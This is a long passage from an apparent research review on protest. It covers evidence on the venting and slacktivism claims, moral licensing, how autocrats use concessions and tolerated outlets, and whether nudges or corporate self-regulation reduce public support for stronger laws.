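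### When experts think disruption pays

Academics who study protest mostly think nonviolent disruption helps a cause that the public supports. *Social Change and Protests* (Apollo Surveys, 2023) surveyed 120 experts in sociology, political science and related fields, who ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruptive tactics as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success. Of these experts, 69 per cent thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues with high public awareness and support, such as climate change. Only 30 per cent thought so for issues that people know about but don't support, such as opposition to vaccines.

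Colin Davis, a respondent who also co-wrote the Just Stop Oil study, gave a reason for the difference. When the public already agrees with a movement, it needs only to draw attention to the gap between opinion and policy, and it can succeed even if people dislike the protesters. If most people oppose the demand, more attention may just remind officials of that. The experts know the same studies, so their judgements are not independent evidence, and people who choose to study movements may be inclined to think well of them.

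Neither situation covers causes that most people have barely thought about. For years, these included the AI risks that led a few people to go on hunger strike outside AI companies. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that a little-known movement might start with more extreme action and become more moderate once people have heard of it. Just Stop Oil shows a problem with that advice, because most people learned the group's name but not what it wanted.

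## Does protesting use up the will to protest?

The venting claim is that protesters do less once they have marched. Just Stop Oil's protests made bystanders less sympathetic to it, which is a separate effect. The Tea Party evidence counts against the venting claim, but that study compared counties, and the 2009 and 2010 rallies may have drawn different people.

The effect of protesting on individuals is harder to measure, because people who march are already more willing to protest than others. Researchers therefore need some people to march for a reason unrelated to their politics.

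### Paying students to count a crowd

In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues created such a reason in Hong Kong. People marched there for democratic rights every 1 July, the anniversary of the city's return from British to Chinese rule. The 2017 and 2018 marches were legal, peaceful and fairly small, at around 50,000 people.

In June 2017, about 1,100 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology answered a survey. The researchers offered a random group of them HK$350 (about US$45) to spend five minutes helping to estimate the size of the crowd at the coming march. They paid for information rather than attendance because paying people to march might have attracted people unlike the usual protesters. A second random group got a similar offer to report on crowding in metro stations the following weekend, and this comparison showed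 that the money alone had no effect. The researchers then asked about attendance at the 2018 march, when nobody was paid.

The results cover the 849 students who completed every survey. In 2017 only 1.2 per cent of students without the march offer went, and the offer raised attendance by 10.6 percentage points. In 2018, 2.5 per cent of students without the offer went, and those who had received it a year earlier were 5 points more likely to go. Dividing the second effect by the first gives the effect of having marched once:

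5.0 ÷ 10.6 = 0.47

For every 100 students whom the offer brought to the first march, about 47 extra students came to the second. If marching used up the will to march, this number would be negative. The figure of 47 per 100 is slightly higher than the usual rate of return at the university, where 24 to 43 per cent of students who marched one year marched again the next.

### Going with classmates

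The researchers had also sorted the students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of study, and varied how many in each group received the march offer. In some groups nobody did, and in the others the target was 1, 50 or 75 per cent of the students in the study. Most groups had only 10 to 20 students, so 1 per cent meant one student or none.

The table shows how much more likely invited students were to march than uninvited students in the same group, in percentage points.

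| Share of group invited in 2017 | Effect on marching in 2017 | Effect on marching in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +13.3 | −3.3 |
| 50% | +10.5 | +2.9 |
| 75% | +10.5 | +8.4 |

In 2017, the offer worked about equally well regardless of how many classmates received it. A year later, the effect persisted only among students invited along with at least half their group.

Bursztyn and colleagues think this is because students made friends by marching together. If existing friendships were the cause, uninvited students with many invited classmates would also have marched more in 2018, but they didn't. In the groups with many invitations, invited students were more likely than uninvited ones to report new or stronger friendships with politically active people. Friends also make it easier to turn up, by agreeing where to meet or noticing who is missing. Among invited students in the 75 per cent groups,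 more than 40 per cent of those who planned to march in 2018 did so, by far the highest rate in the study. Changes in political views didn't match the pattern, although the estimates were imprecise.

The evidence on friendship is only suggestive. The researchers asked about it after the 2018 march, so some of the friendships may have begun there. The increase in friendship was also no larger in the 75 per cent groups than in the 50 per cent groups, although attendance rose much more in the 75 per cent groups.

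Students who were the only ones in their group to be invited marched less in 2018. This is the only result that looks like venting, but it came from at most about 20 students and was no longer statistically clear once Bursztyn and colleagues controlled for gender. If marching satisfied people, it should also have satisfied those who went with classmates. The students invited alone may simply not have enjoyed going alone.

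The experiment was better able to detect marching energising people than draining them, because so few uninvited students marched in 2018 that attendance had little room to fall. Only about 38 of the 849 students marched that year, so a few students' decisions could noticeably change the estimates. The researchers also tracked only marching, so they would have missed a student who marched again the next year but stopped giving money. And a student who marches again after a year of government silence might not do so after a concession.

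Students reported their own attendance, so some who had taken the offer may have exaggerated it to please the researchers. But they had no reason to exaggerate more when their classmates had also been invited.

### Leaving it to others

An earlier study by four of the five researchers seems to contradict this. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2019), they surveyed more than 1,200 students at the same university before an earlier July march. A week ahead, they asked the students whether they planned to go and what share of their fellow students planned to, and rewarded accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random subset the true share.

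Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent were planning to go. A student who had guessed 10 per cent would learn that the march would be bigger than expected, and one who had guessed 30 per cent would learn that it would be smaller. Students who had guessed too low became less likely to march, and those who had guessed too high became more likely. If the researchers had averaged all the students together, the two effects could have cancelled out and the information would have seemed to make no difference.

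This is free-riding, since a student who expects a big crowd can leave the marching to others. Venting doesn't explain it, because venting follows action, and these students changed their minds before the march, when they had only answered a survey. The news didn't discourage them by making the movement look weaker either, since hearing that many others plan to march should make it look stronger and bring more people out.

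Venting and free-riding can look the same from outside. A small march might follow a huge one because the first satisfied the marchers, or because supporters thought the movement no longer needed them. Organisers worried about free-riding should avoid boasting about the expected crowd, while those worried about venting should ask marchers for something more soon after the march.

The two Hong Kong experiments are compatible because Cantoni and colleagues changed what students believed about the university at large, while Bursztyn and colleagues changed what those students' classmates did. Students can rely on strangers to make a protest large, but they depend on people they know for company.

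### Pins, comments and petitions

Critics of online activism apply the venting claim mostly to acts that take almost no effort, which they call "slacktivism". Someone who shares a post may feel that they have helped and then skip the demonstration.

The best-known evidence comes from Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza, who in 2014 distinguished token support, such as wearing a pin, from meaningful support, such as giving money or time. They asked one group to wear a pin for a cause where people could see it, and gave another group the pin in an envelope. Those who had shown support publicly were then less willing to help than those who had done so privately. The researchers suggested that public supporters had already made a good impression, while private supporters wanted to act consistently with their values.

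That doesn't show that wearing the pin reduced anyone's support. For that, public supporters would have to do less than people who were never offered a pin. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues, 2022) points out that in two of the 2014 studies, token supporters did not differ significantly from people who had given no support. Accepting a pin privately may have made people more generous, while displaying one publicly had little or no effect.

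Schumann and Klein (2015), in *Substitute or stepping stone?*, made the right comparison and found that commenting online reduced people's willingness to do more. They introduced Belgian students to a fictional environmental group and told them that its members shared their views. Half then wrote a supportive comment for the group's website, and the other half only read the site. Afterwards, all the students rated, on a seven-point scale, their willingness to represent the group at a panel discussion about a planned highway. The commenters averaged 4.1 and the readers 4.8. In a second experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 4.3.

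The commenters didn't feel noticeably better about themselves than the readers did, but they felt less responsible for helping the group offline, apparently because they thought they had already contributed. In a third experiment, everyone wrote a comment, and the researchers told some students that it had secured the group's success and others that it hadn't been enough. Students who were told the group had succeeded were less willing to join a demonstration (3.7 versus 4.9) and less likely to sign a paper petition on the desk.

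This is the best evidence for venting, but it is modest. The three experiments had 76, 59 and 48 participants, and the students answered only minutes after commenting. Schumann and Klein expect the feeling of having done enough to wear off, and recommend longer studies. The third experiment also had no group that wrote nothing. Students who believed the group was now going to succeed had less reason to demonstrate, so part of the difference may be closer to free-riding than to venting.

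Signing a petition seems less likely to have this effect. According to Schumann and Klein's review of earlier work, one study found that signing an online petition did not change people's willingness to join a demonstration for the same cause, and others found that it made them more willing to donate.

An experiment with a longer follow-up also found little evidence of venting. In *All click, no action?*, 143 participants at a British university visited the website of an invented campaign against domestic violence and chose whether to share an article from it. The researchers told some of them that support on social media made a big difference to the campaign and others that it made little. A week later, they asked how much the participants had done for other causes. Those who had shared the article reported more activism, but only if they were already active online and had been told that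 social media support made a big difference. Only 36 participants chose to share, and they may have been keener to begin with.

*Twenty Years of Digital Media Effects on Civic and Political Participation* combines hundreds of studies from more than 50 countries and finds that people who use digital media more also take part more in civic and political life offline. That may only be because politically active people go online to follow politics. Still, this positive link would be surprising if online activism were replacing a lot of activity on the streets.

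### Does a good deed excuse the next one?

Venting resembles moral licensing, a more general idea in psychology in which people do one good thing and then excuse themselves from the next. In the 2001 study that started this research, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had chosen a black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Later researchers reported similar effects in charity, shopping and environmental behaviour.

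*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) pooled these studies and estimated a fairly small effect of 0.31 standard deviations. It found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that studies finding no effect were less likely to be published. Three attempts to repeat a well-known experiment, in which writing about one's good qualities reduced giving to charity, all failed, the last with 940 people (*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*).

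Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, tested the field as a whole by repeating studies drawn at random from 53 papers. They publicly registered their methods beforehand and ran the studies online with about two and a half times as many participants as the originals. The table compares their results for 25 findings with the original results.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
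|---|---|---|
| Licensing (a good act leads to less good behaviour) | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency (a good act leads to more) | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

Most of the original studies were too small. If the replications found the true effect sizes, a typical original study had about an 11 per cent chance of detecting its effect. The five cases of consistency all concerned environmental behaviour or charitable giving, which are closer to activism than the two cases of licensing. One of those two was only borderline, and the other concerned reporting income dishonestly.

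Because Donnelly and colleagues worked only online, they may have missed an effect that depends on an audience. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for unpublished studies, it estimated the effect at 0.51 standard deviations when other people were watching and zero when nobody was. This could explain why the 2014 pin studies found a difference between public and private support.

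Moussaoui and colleagues tried to separate the two motives in three experiments on blood donation. Before asking for a small act of support, they had participants imagine either helping an old person or trying to impress a job interviewer. In the first experiment, students in the helping condition who accepted a badge were more likely to volunteer for a donation campaign than those who got no badge. In the third, students in the interview condition who wrote a slogan were less likely to report giving blood two to three weeks later. Neither result appeared consistently, and neither effect was clearly different from zero when the researchers pooled all three experiments.

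How people are asked to act again may matter more. *Influences of past moral behavior on* (2024), another meta-analysis, found that one good act reliably led to more only in "foot-in-the-door" studies, where a researcher asks for a small favour and then a larger one, and only when the requests were for a good cause. Organisers do much the same when they email people who signed a petition to invite them to a meeting.

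The evidence therefore tentatively supports the venting claim for small public gestures, such as posting a comment or wearing a badge. The effect appears shortly afterward, mainly when people think the gesture has achieved its aim or made them look good. There is little sign of it after people sign petitions, and people who march with others they know become more willing to act again. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on strikes, blockades or hunger strikes, which may exhaust people for reasons other than satisfaction.

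## Do concessions and permitted outlets end the pressure?

Marching with friends seems to make people more willing to march again, but officials can still weaken a movement by making concessions or offering people a safer place to complain. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, American scholars who had worked with the welfare rights campaigns of the 1960s, argued that officials do both, and that the movement's own organisers help them.

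### Why organisers might end a protest

Piven and Cloward studied four American movements: the unemployed in the Depression, the workers who built the big industrial unions of the 1930s, the civil rights movement and the National Welfare Rights Organization. They argued, as the historian Eric Hobsbawm summarized it in a 1978 review for The New York Review of Books, that poor people stay quiet most of the time because they know how weak they are. Occasionally an upheaval such as the Depression disrupts their lives and voting habits, which divides politicians and makes them nervous. People then break the rules they deal with most directly. Officials can ignore a crowd of welfare claimants outside a state capitol more easily than the same crowd breaking up a relief office.

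Officials respond to disruption with concessions, and also offer new complaints procedures and jobs for the leaders. The organisers see a chance to build something permanent, so they recruit members and start lobbying, and the disruption stops. But in Piven and Cloward's view, only the disruption had moved the officials, who can now take back some of what they gave. The welfare rights group lobbied during its declining years, with little influence.

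This account combines appeasement and channelling but leads to different advice from the usual sceptic's. Piven and Cloward thought that unions and the vote were real gains, and that protesters should cause as much trouble as they can while the chance lasts. They also thought that what protesters can win depends more on circumstances than on their demands, so black southerners would probably still have got the vote if they had demanded land reform.

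The main reply is that people keep what disruption wins by organising. Hobsbawm pointed out that few industrial workers would hesitate to choose a corrupt union over no union. How long a gain lasts also depends on what kind of gain it is. Congress has to renew a relief budget every year, and the federal government sharply cut its work programme for the unemployed in 1937. Federal officials enforced the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which stayed largely intact until the Supreme Court weakened it in 2013, long after the marches had ended.

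Other critics doubted that disruption explained as much as Piven and Cloward thought. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a 1980 article in the magazine Dissent, objects that they concentrate on four famous and often violent strikes of 1934 and leave out the political conflict between 1933 and 1935 over labour law. That conflict concerned questions left unsettled by Section 7(a), the clause in a 1933 law that promised American workers the right to organise. The article adds that many of the cities with the highest relief payments, such as Rochester and Buffalo, are missing from Piven and Cloward's discussion of protest. That weakens their case, although those cities may have had protests that the book left out, or may have paid more for other reasons.

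The argument also has a timing problem. Most protest waves shrink quickly whatever anyone does, and organisers may turn to committees and membership drives because the crowds are already thinning. Organisation would then follow the decline rather than cause it. A sample of four large, famous movements can't show which comes first.

### The week after a concession

Piven and Cloward's account requires protesters to go home after a concession. Leuschner and Hellmeier (2024), in *State Concessions and Protest Mobilization in Authoritarian Regimes*, tested whether they do. They studied 2,587 anti-government protests in 18 autocracies between 1991 and 2012, grouping those in the same place within a week of each other into 1,194 episodes. For each week of protest, they recorded any concessions and counted the protests in the same place during the following week.

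Leuschner and Hellmeier analyzed the data week by week because simpler comparisons can mislead. In another dataset, protests that won a concession lasted almost seven days on average, while the others lasted two. But governments may concede because a protest has already lasted a long time. The weekly data let the researchers adjust for how large and violent the protests had been, what people had demanded and how recently they had last protested.

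Each concession went with about 40 per cent more protests in the following week. However, the starting number is small. In their simplest model, which has no adjustments and gives a slightly larger effect, a week without a concession leads on average to 0.27 protests in the same place the week after. With one concession, the figure is

0.27 × 1.53 = 0.41

Most episodes in the data lasted only a week, so in most places the protests stopped soon afterwards with or without a concession. A concession made them somewhat more likely to continue.

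Leuschner and Hellmeier give two reasons why concessions fail to calm people. One is that protesters' demands change. Where the state suppresses independent organisations, people often learn how many others are discontented only when a protest breaks out, and they work out what they want during the protests. By the time a government grants the original demand, protesters may want something else. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters first asked only for the withdrawal of the extradition bill, but within weeks they had five demands, including an inquiry into police violence and popular elections. The movement also had no leaders with whom the government could have made a deal.

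The other reason is that people can't trust the promise. Voters in a democracy can punish a government that breaks its word, but under an autocrat people can do little except protest again. Since restarting a protest is harder than continuing one, they have good reason to keep protesting until the government delivers. Many in Hong Kong feared that the authorities would bring the extradition bill back later. Leuschner and Hellmeier note that the security law of 2020 again allowed extradition to mainland China.

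A concession can also make a government look weak. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1856 that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform. Kishishita, Takagi and Tung (2019), in *Concessions and Information Cascades in Autocracies*, explain this danger with a model of an information cascade, in which people copy others because they take others' actions as a sign of what they know. If a few people see a concession as weakness and keep protesting, many who had no view of their own may join them.

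The 40 per cent figure uses a broad definition of concession. Leuschner and Hellmeier included conciliatory statements and "neutral" responses, such as asking a third party to help settle the dispute. Neutral responses were the most common kind, and governments fully met the demands in fewer than 2 per cent of protests. The study therefore mostly measures what happens after a vague or partial response, so it is a fair test of appeasement but provides little evidence about protesters who win outright.

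The study design best suited to testing causation gives a weaker result. In a difference-in-differences comparison, Leuschner and Hellmeier found that, with all adjustments, the first concession in an episode was followed by 0.38 more protests a week, an estimate just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They cannot rule out that governments concede to protests they expect to last.

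Leuschner and Hellmeier also counted protests, not protesters. If 10,000 people hold one rally, and after a concession 3,000 of them hold two, the data show protest doubling while the movement loses most of its people. A week is also a short time in which to look for an effect. They accept that a concession might bring out more protests at first and still prevent a revolution later. Their findings are evidence against the idea that a small concession makes everyone stop protesting at once, but they would not reveal a slower loss of support.

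Earlier case studies reached different conclusions. In one that Leuschner and Hellmeier cite, the Shah's mixture of concessions and repression increased opposition in Iran before the 1979 revolution. In another, on Kyrgyzstan, concessions stopped protest from spreading even when they were unrelated to the protesters' grievances.

### How a promise can split a crowd

Autocrats' promises of reform sometimes end protests, even though autocrats often break them afterwards. Sasha de Vogel and Jessica Sun built a model to explain this in *Concessions and Protest Demobilization* (2026). They divide protesters into moderates, who value a promise of reform in itself because it shows that the ruler has recognised them, and radicals, who value only reforms that take effect. Neither group alone is large enough to hold the ruler to a promise.

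Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 moderates and 40 radicals are protesting, and that it takes 75 people to make the authority keep its word. The authority promises a reform. The table shows what happens if the promise satisfies 30 of the moderates, or only 20.

| | Before the promise | 30 moderates go home | 20 moderates go home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates still protesting | 60 | 30 | 40 |
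| Radicals still protesting | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Enough to enforce the promise? | Yes | No | Yes |

When 30 moderates leave, the remaining 70 can no longer enforce anything. The radicals never believed the promise, but they have no reason to continue a protest that can't succeed, so they leave as well. The authority is then free to drop the reform. An observer might conclude that the promise satisfied all 100 people, although it satisfied only the 30 moderates.

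When only 20 leave, the protest continues and the authority has to deliver. The outcome depends on a few people, since the movement can survive losing 25 but collapses if it loses 26. A movement twice as large, with 120 moderates and 80 radicals, would easily survive the same promise, because 140 people would remain even if half the moderates went home.

De Vogel and Sun conclude that concessions work less well as moderates lose trust in the ruler. If the ruler has broken promises before, fewer moderates will take the next one as a sign of good faith and leave. An autocrat can therefore use this tactic only so many times. This also helps to reconcile their model with Leuschner and Hellmeier's result, because an average across many protests would include governments with different levels of public trust.

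The numbers above depend on protesters staying home once they leave. If they return as soon as the authority breaks its word, a false concession does not end the pressure. Governments seem to avoid this by waiting. The preprint *Buying Time* uses subsidy reforms in Jordan and Egypt to argue that governments reverse an unpopular measure just long enough to break a protest's momentum, then bring it back. In January 1977, for example, Egypt's government raised food prices, faced two days of riots and cancelled the increases. Over the following years it raised the price of subsidised bread in small steps and shrank the loaf.

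Autocrats are most likely to carry out the concessions that change policy least, according to an earlier article by de Vogel, *Reneging and the subversion of protest-driven policy change in autocracies* (2024). De Vogel also found that governments broke their word less often when protesters had gone home after the concession. This seems to contradict the idea that protesters must stay out to enforce a promise, but it doesn't show that going home makes a government more likely to keep its word. People may go home because officials have already begun to deliver, and a campaign with a modest demand is easier both to satisfy and to send home.

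De Vogel and Sun illustrate their model with Morocco. On 20 February 2011, during the Arab uprisings, thousands of Moroccans marched for democratic reform in several cities. The 20 February Movement brought together young secular activists, left-wing groups and the Islamist organisation Justice and Charity. On 9 March King Mohammed VI promised a new constitution, and the government soon raised public-sector pay. Most political parties supported the constitution, which voters approved in July by more than 98 per cent on the official count. The king kept his control over the army and religious affairs. Justice and Charity, which had rejected the reform, left the movement in December, and the protests dwindled.

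The sequence fits the model. The people most open to the promise dropped out first, and a more radical group left after the crowds had shrunk. *Policy Concessions*, a conference paper on Morocco and Egypt, similarly argues that concessions won part of the opposition over to the regime and made it harder for opponents with different ideologies to cooperate.

According to *How Do Liberalized Autocracies Repress Dissent*, the Moroccan regime tends to combine concessions with repression when it faces a medium-sized threat, so it is hard to say whether the king's promise or repression thinned the crowds. In *Demobilization in Morocco*, Badran (2018) used interviews about the movement to question whether consistent use of either concessions or repression explains why it faded. The king did not simply break his word, since Morocco got a new constitution, which counts as a policy outcome even though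 it left most of his power in place.

### Ignoring people can calm them too

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking individuals how they would react. *The forgotten protest dynamics* (2026) reports an online experiment with 2,427 people in Argentina in March 2024. Everyone read about an imaginary protest against an unpopular bill, in which the police did not intervene. The control group read nothing more, while the other groups also read that the government had ignored the protesters, met some of their demands or given in completely. Participants then rated how angry and hopeful they felt and how likely they were to join the next protest.

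In the experiment, people who read about a partial or full concession were less angry than the control group, and less angry people were less willing to protest again. But among equally angry people, those who had read about a partial concession were more willing to join the next protest. Because these two effects work against each other, the experiment is weaker evidence that partial concessions stop people from protesting than the drop in anger alone suggests.

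Participants whose protest the government had ignored also became less angry and less hopeful. The researcher had not expected the drop in anger. Both changes were associated with less willingness to protest. The researcher suggests that when a government does nothing, people have no visible opponent to be angry with. If so, an official who wants protests to subside may not need to concede anything, and a fall in protest after an empty promise may have little to do with the promise.

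The experiment assigned the government's response at random but not the emotions, so it can't prove that feeling calmer makes people protest less. Reading about somebody else's protest over an unnamed bill also differs greatly from losing a week's wages in a strike. Leuschner and Hellmeier, however, cite research on Egypt under Hosni Mubarak, where inaction that looked like contempt could lead to more protest. In a survey of 1,713 American adults around the 2024 election, anger was associated with support for political violence mainly among people who felt the system ignored them, PsyPost reports in *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored*. But that is a correlation, and people inclined to violence may be quicker to feel ignored.

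### Tolerated protest in China

An authority can channel protest without conceding anything in advance, by deciding where people may complain. China's government tolerates many local protests over unpaid wages, seized land and pollution, but suppresses attempts to link them across regions. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen explained in *Regularizing Rioting* (2013) why a strong government might choose this.

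Beijing has trouble finding out which groups are angry enough to be dangerous. It has no competitive elections or free press, and local officials have strong reasons to hide bad news. Suppose officials have taken land from 100 villages, and ten are close to revolt. If Beijing can't tell which ten, it must either compensate all 100 or risk ten uprisings. If it tolerates protest, the ten reveal themselves by protesting, and it can compensate them and punish the local officials responsible.

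This works only if protesting carries some risk, but not too much. If it were easy and safe, all 100 villages would protest in the hope of compensation, and Beijing would learn nothing. If it were too dangerous, nobody would protest until they were ready to revolt. A government that both tolerates and harasses protesters may therefore be acting consistently. Lohmann's account of marches also relies on protest being a burden, but here the government decides how heavy that burden is.

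The safety valve metaphor fits this only loosely. A valve releases steam without changing the boiler, whereas in Lorentzen's model the pressure falls because the government pays people or removes an official. The protesters often get what they asked for. Concessions may still make wider change less likely, since groups that have settled their own grievance have less reason to join others in demanding a free press or elections. It is hard to know whether they would otherwise have done so, and we can't infer it from the number of local protests.

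A field experiment suggests that a permitted outlet works better when people have an alternative. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to the websites of 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third answered. Counties answered noticeably more often when the writer mentioned organising with others or complaining to a higher level of government, but not when the writer claimed to be a loyal party member. So officials were partly responding to what might happen outside the website. If everyone had relied on the website alone, officials would probably have replied less often.

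### Petitions and consultations in democracies

The Chinese logic applies only in part to a democracy. Elected governments can learn who is angry from polls, newspapers and opposition parties, so they need official petitions less. They also can't easily stop people from petitioning and protesting at the same time. On Britain's parliamentary petitions site, the government replies to any petition with 10,000 signatures, and MPs consider debating any with 100,000. In March 2019 about six million people signed one to cancel Britain's departure from the European Union. The government refused, and MPs held a debate that changed nothing. In the same week, hundreds of thousands of people marched through London for another referendum, so the site had not kept opponents of Brexit off the streets.

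Consultations fit the idea of channelling better, because officials control the questions, the timetable and the summary of the answers. Arnstein's ladder of participation puts consultation one rung below placation. Gamson called it co-optation when a group gets a hearing but no change in the decision.

Some consultations partly bind officials. American federal agencies must publish most draft rules, invite comments and answer the significant ones, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. That gives ordinary people legal leverage over the decision, but they may not be the ones who benefit. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, compared around 30 rules with almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses asked for, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. Businesses may have sent more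 detailed and useful comments. Even so, a campaign that moves from street protest to filing comments is entering a process in which its opponents usually do better.

Promises should be more trustworthy in a democracy, because voters can remove a government that breaks them. Leuschner and Hellmeier think the mistrust they describe exists in democracies too, but in a milder form. If they are right, protesters in democracies take less risk when they go home after a promise, and appeasement may work better than it does under autocrats because governments keep more of their promises. But elections don't guarantee that governments will keep them. In Tunisia, which became a democracy after its 2011 uprising, officials negotiated repeatedly with protesters over investment in mining towns and never carried out the plan. Voters also don't necessarily reward a government for giving way, as Leuschner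 found with the Swedish school closures.

To test channelling in a democracy, researchers could compare planning disputes in which a council opened a consultation with similar disputes in which it didn't, and record the number of protests and the final decision in each. The results would support channelling if the disputes with a consultation had fewer protests but the decisions moved no further towards the objectors.

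## Do weak or voluntary measures reduce support for stronger ones?

A promise that doesn't end a protest may still satisfy the wider public. Most people never join a protest, and they often hear about an issue only when an official or a company announces a plan to deal with it. Researchers have tested whether weak measures reduce the public's support for stronger ones, mostly with surveys about the environment. Early experiments found that they did, but several later ones, designed to be closer to real politics, did not find this effect.

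### A nudge and a tax

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments in 2019 on whether a mild climate policy lowers support for a strong one. The mild policy was a "nudge", which steers people's choices without forbidding anything or charging them. Here, power companies would sign customers up for renewable energy unless they opted out. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

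In the first experiment, 201 people read about both policies and imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70 per cent of them adopted it. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 per cent chose the tax, with or without the nudge. They could have chosen both, so some people seem to have wanted the tax only when no easier option was available.

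The gap in support for the carbon tax was about 8 points in a larger repeat of the experiment, just short of statistical significance, and 19 points in a second experiment that stressed how much the tax would raise prices. The second experiment also tested a nudge to save for a pension, which did not lower support for the tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

The last experiment tested whether information would help. It had about 190 people in each group.

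| What participants considered first | Support for the carbon tax |
|---|---|
| The tax | 70% |
| The nudge | 60% |
| The nudge, with a note on how little it would cut emissions | 72% |
| The nudge, with a note that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes | 73% |

Participants in these experiments generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. Once they learned how little the nudge achieved, it no longer reduced their support for the tax. They still liked the nudge about as much as before, so its advocates would lose little support by being honest about its small effect.

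The effect also appeared among people trained in public policy. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in a role that influenced policy, 76 per cent supported the tax when they considered it first and 59 per cent when they considered the nudge first. But all these choices were hypothetical, and participants made them within minutes of reading about the policies.

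Even if the effect is real, the nudge may be worth having. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would certainly cut emissions by 1 million tons, while the tax would cut them by 20 million if it passed. The nudge does more harm than good only if it lowers the tax's chance of passing by more than

1 ÷ 20 = 5 percentage points

If the tax had no chance of passing anyway, the nudge doesn't hurt its prospects. A 15-point fall in public support could lower the tax's chance of passing by much more than 5 points when a vote is close, but by almost nothing otherwise.

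### Saving electricity at home

People may also feel that enough is being done because they have done something themselves. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. About four years later, Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, surveyed roughly 12,000 people in Japan. Half ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken during the campaign. The rest either read about the campaign without a checklist or read nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

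People who filled in the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and they gave more weight to individual action than to government action (Kubota 2017, *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*). Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it the first time, and those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most.

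Werfel explains that the survey made people feel they had done enough. That fits his finding that a checklist with one very easy action made no difference. It fits less well with his finding that people who ticked a box saying recycling was important became 15 per cent less likely to support the tax. They had only stated an opinion, although it may have reminded them of their own recycling. The checklist also changed only what people were thinking about, not how much electricity either half of the sample had already saved, so the experiment shows the effect of remembering a good deed more than of doing one.

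Other researchers have found the effect in some settings and not in others. Landcare Research reports that among 1,846 owners of small rural properties surveyed in New Zealand, those who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste were less supportive of climate policy. But *Moderating spillover* concludes that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely lowers support for climate policy. It did so only when the policy seemed to put the costs on individuals rather than industry, and even then the effect depended on what people had been thinking about. Werfel asked about a tax, and the New Zealand survey asked about higher petrol and diesel prices. Campaigns for rules on companies may therefore lose less support to substitution than campaigns for a tax that everyone pays.

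### Companies that regulate themselves

Companies have a motive to use voluntary measures to reduce support for stronger laws. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) shows how this could work in an economic model. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so people in the model do it only if the law would improve on what they already have by enough to justify the campaign. Companies can prevent the campaign by cutting pollution just enough that campaigning is no longer worthwhile.

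Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would cut pollution by 60 tons, that each ton cut is worth $1 million to the residents, and that campaigning for the law would cost them $20 million. If the companies do nothing, the residents campaign and end up $40 million better off. If the companies voluntarily cut 41 tons, the law would cut only another 19 tons, worth $19 million. That is less than the campaign would cost, so the residents don't campaign.

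The companies have avoided cutting the last 19 tons, and the residents have gained $41 million instead of $40 million. This is why Maxwell and colleagues conclude that, under some conditions, self-regulation leaves everyone better off once the cost of politics is included. However, the residents have not won a policy outcome in the strict sense, and the companies can go back on their promise more easily than they could break a law.

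Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where membership of conservation groups had grown. They took this growth as a sign that regulation was more likely, so advocacy seems to have had an effect without producing a law. But places where people join conservation groups may also have stricter inspectors or cleaner industries, which could partly explain the link.

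In the model, a token cut of 10 tons doesn't stop the residents from campaigning, because the law is still worth $50 million to them. But *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) found in experiments that fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict environmental regulation. The researchers reached the activists with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation group. The activists' response is surprising. Either they overestimated what the programmes would achieve, as people did with the nudge, or they expected a fight for regulation to be so costly that a modest gain was enough.

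Voluntary measures reduced support for a law most when every company in an industry joined. That makes the tactic harder to use, because each company would prefer to let its competitors pay to protect the industry's reputation. A single company's pledge will probably do less to hold off a law than an industry-wide code, and this difference also matters for AI companies' voluntary commitments.

Later researchers have questioned how often this happens. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, point out that a company's action might have the opposite effect. If a food company announces that it will stop buying eggs from caged hens, people who had never thought about cages may decide there should be a law about them. In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that such announcements can increase support for legislation.

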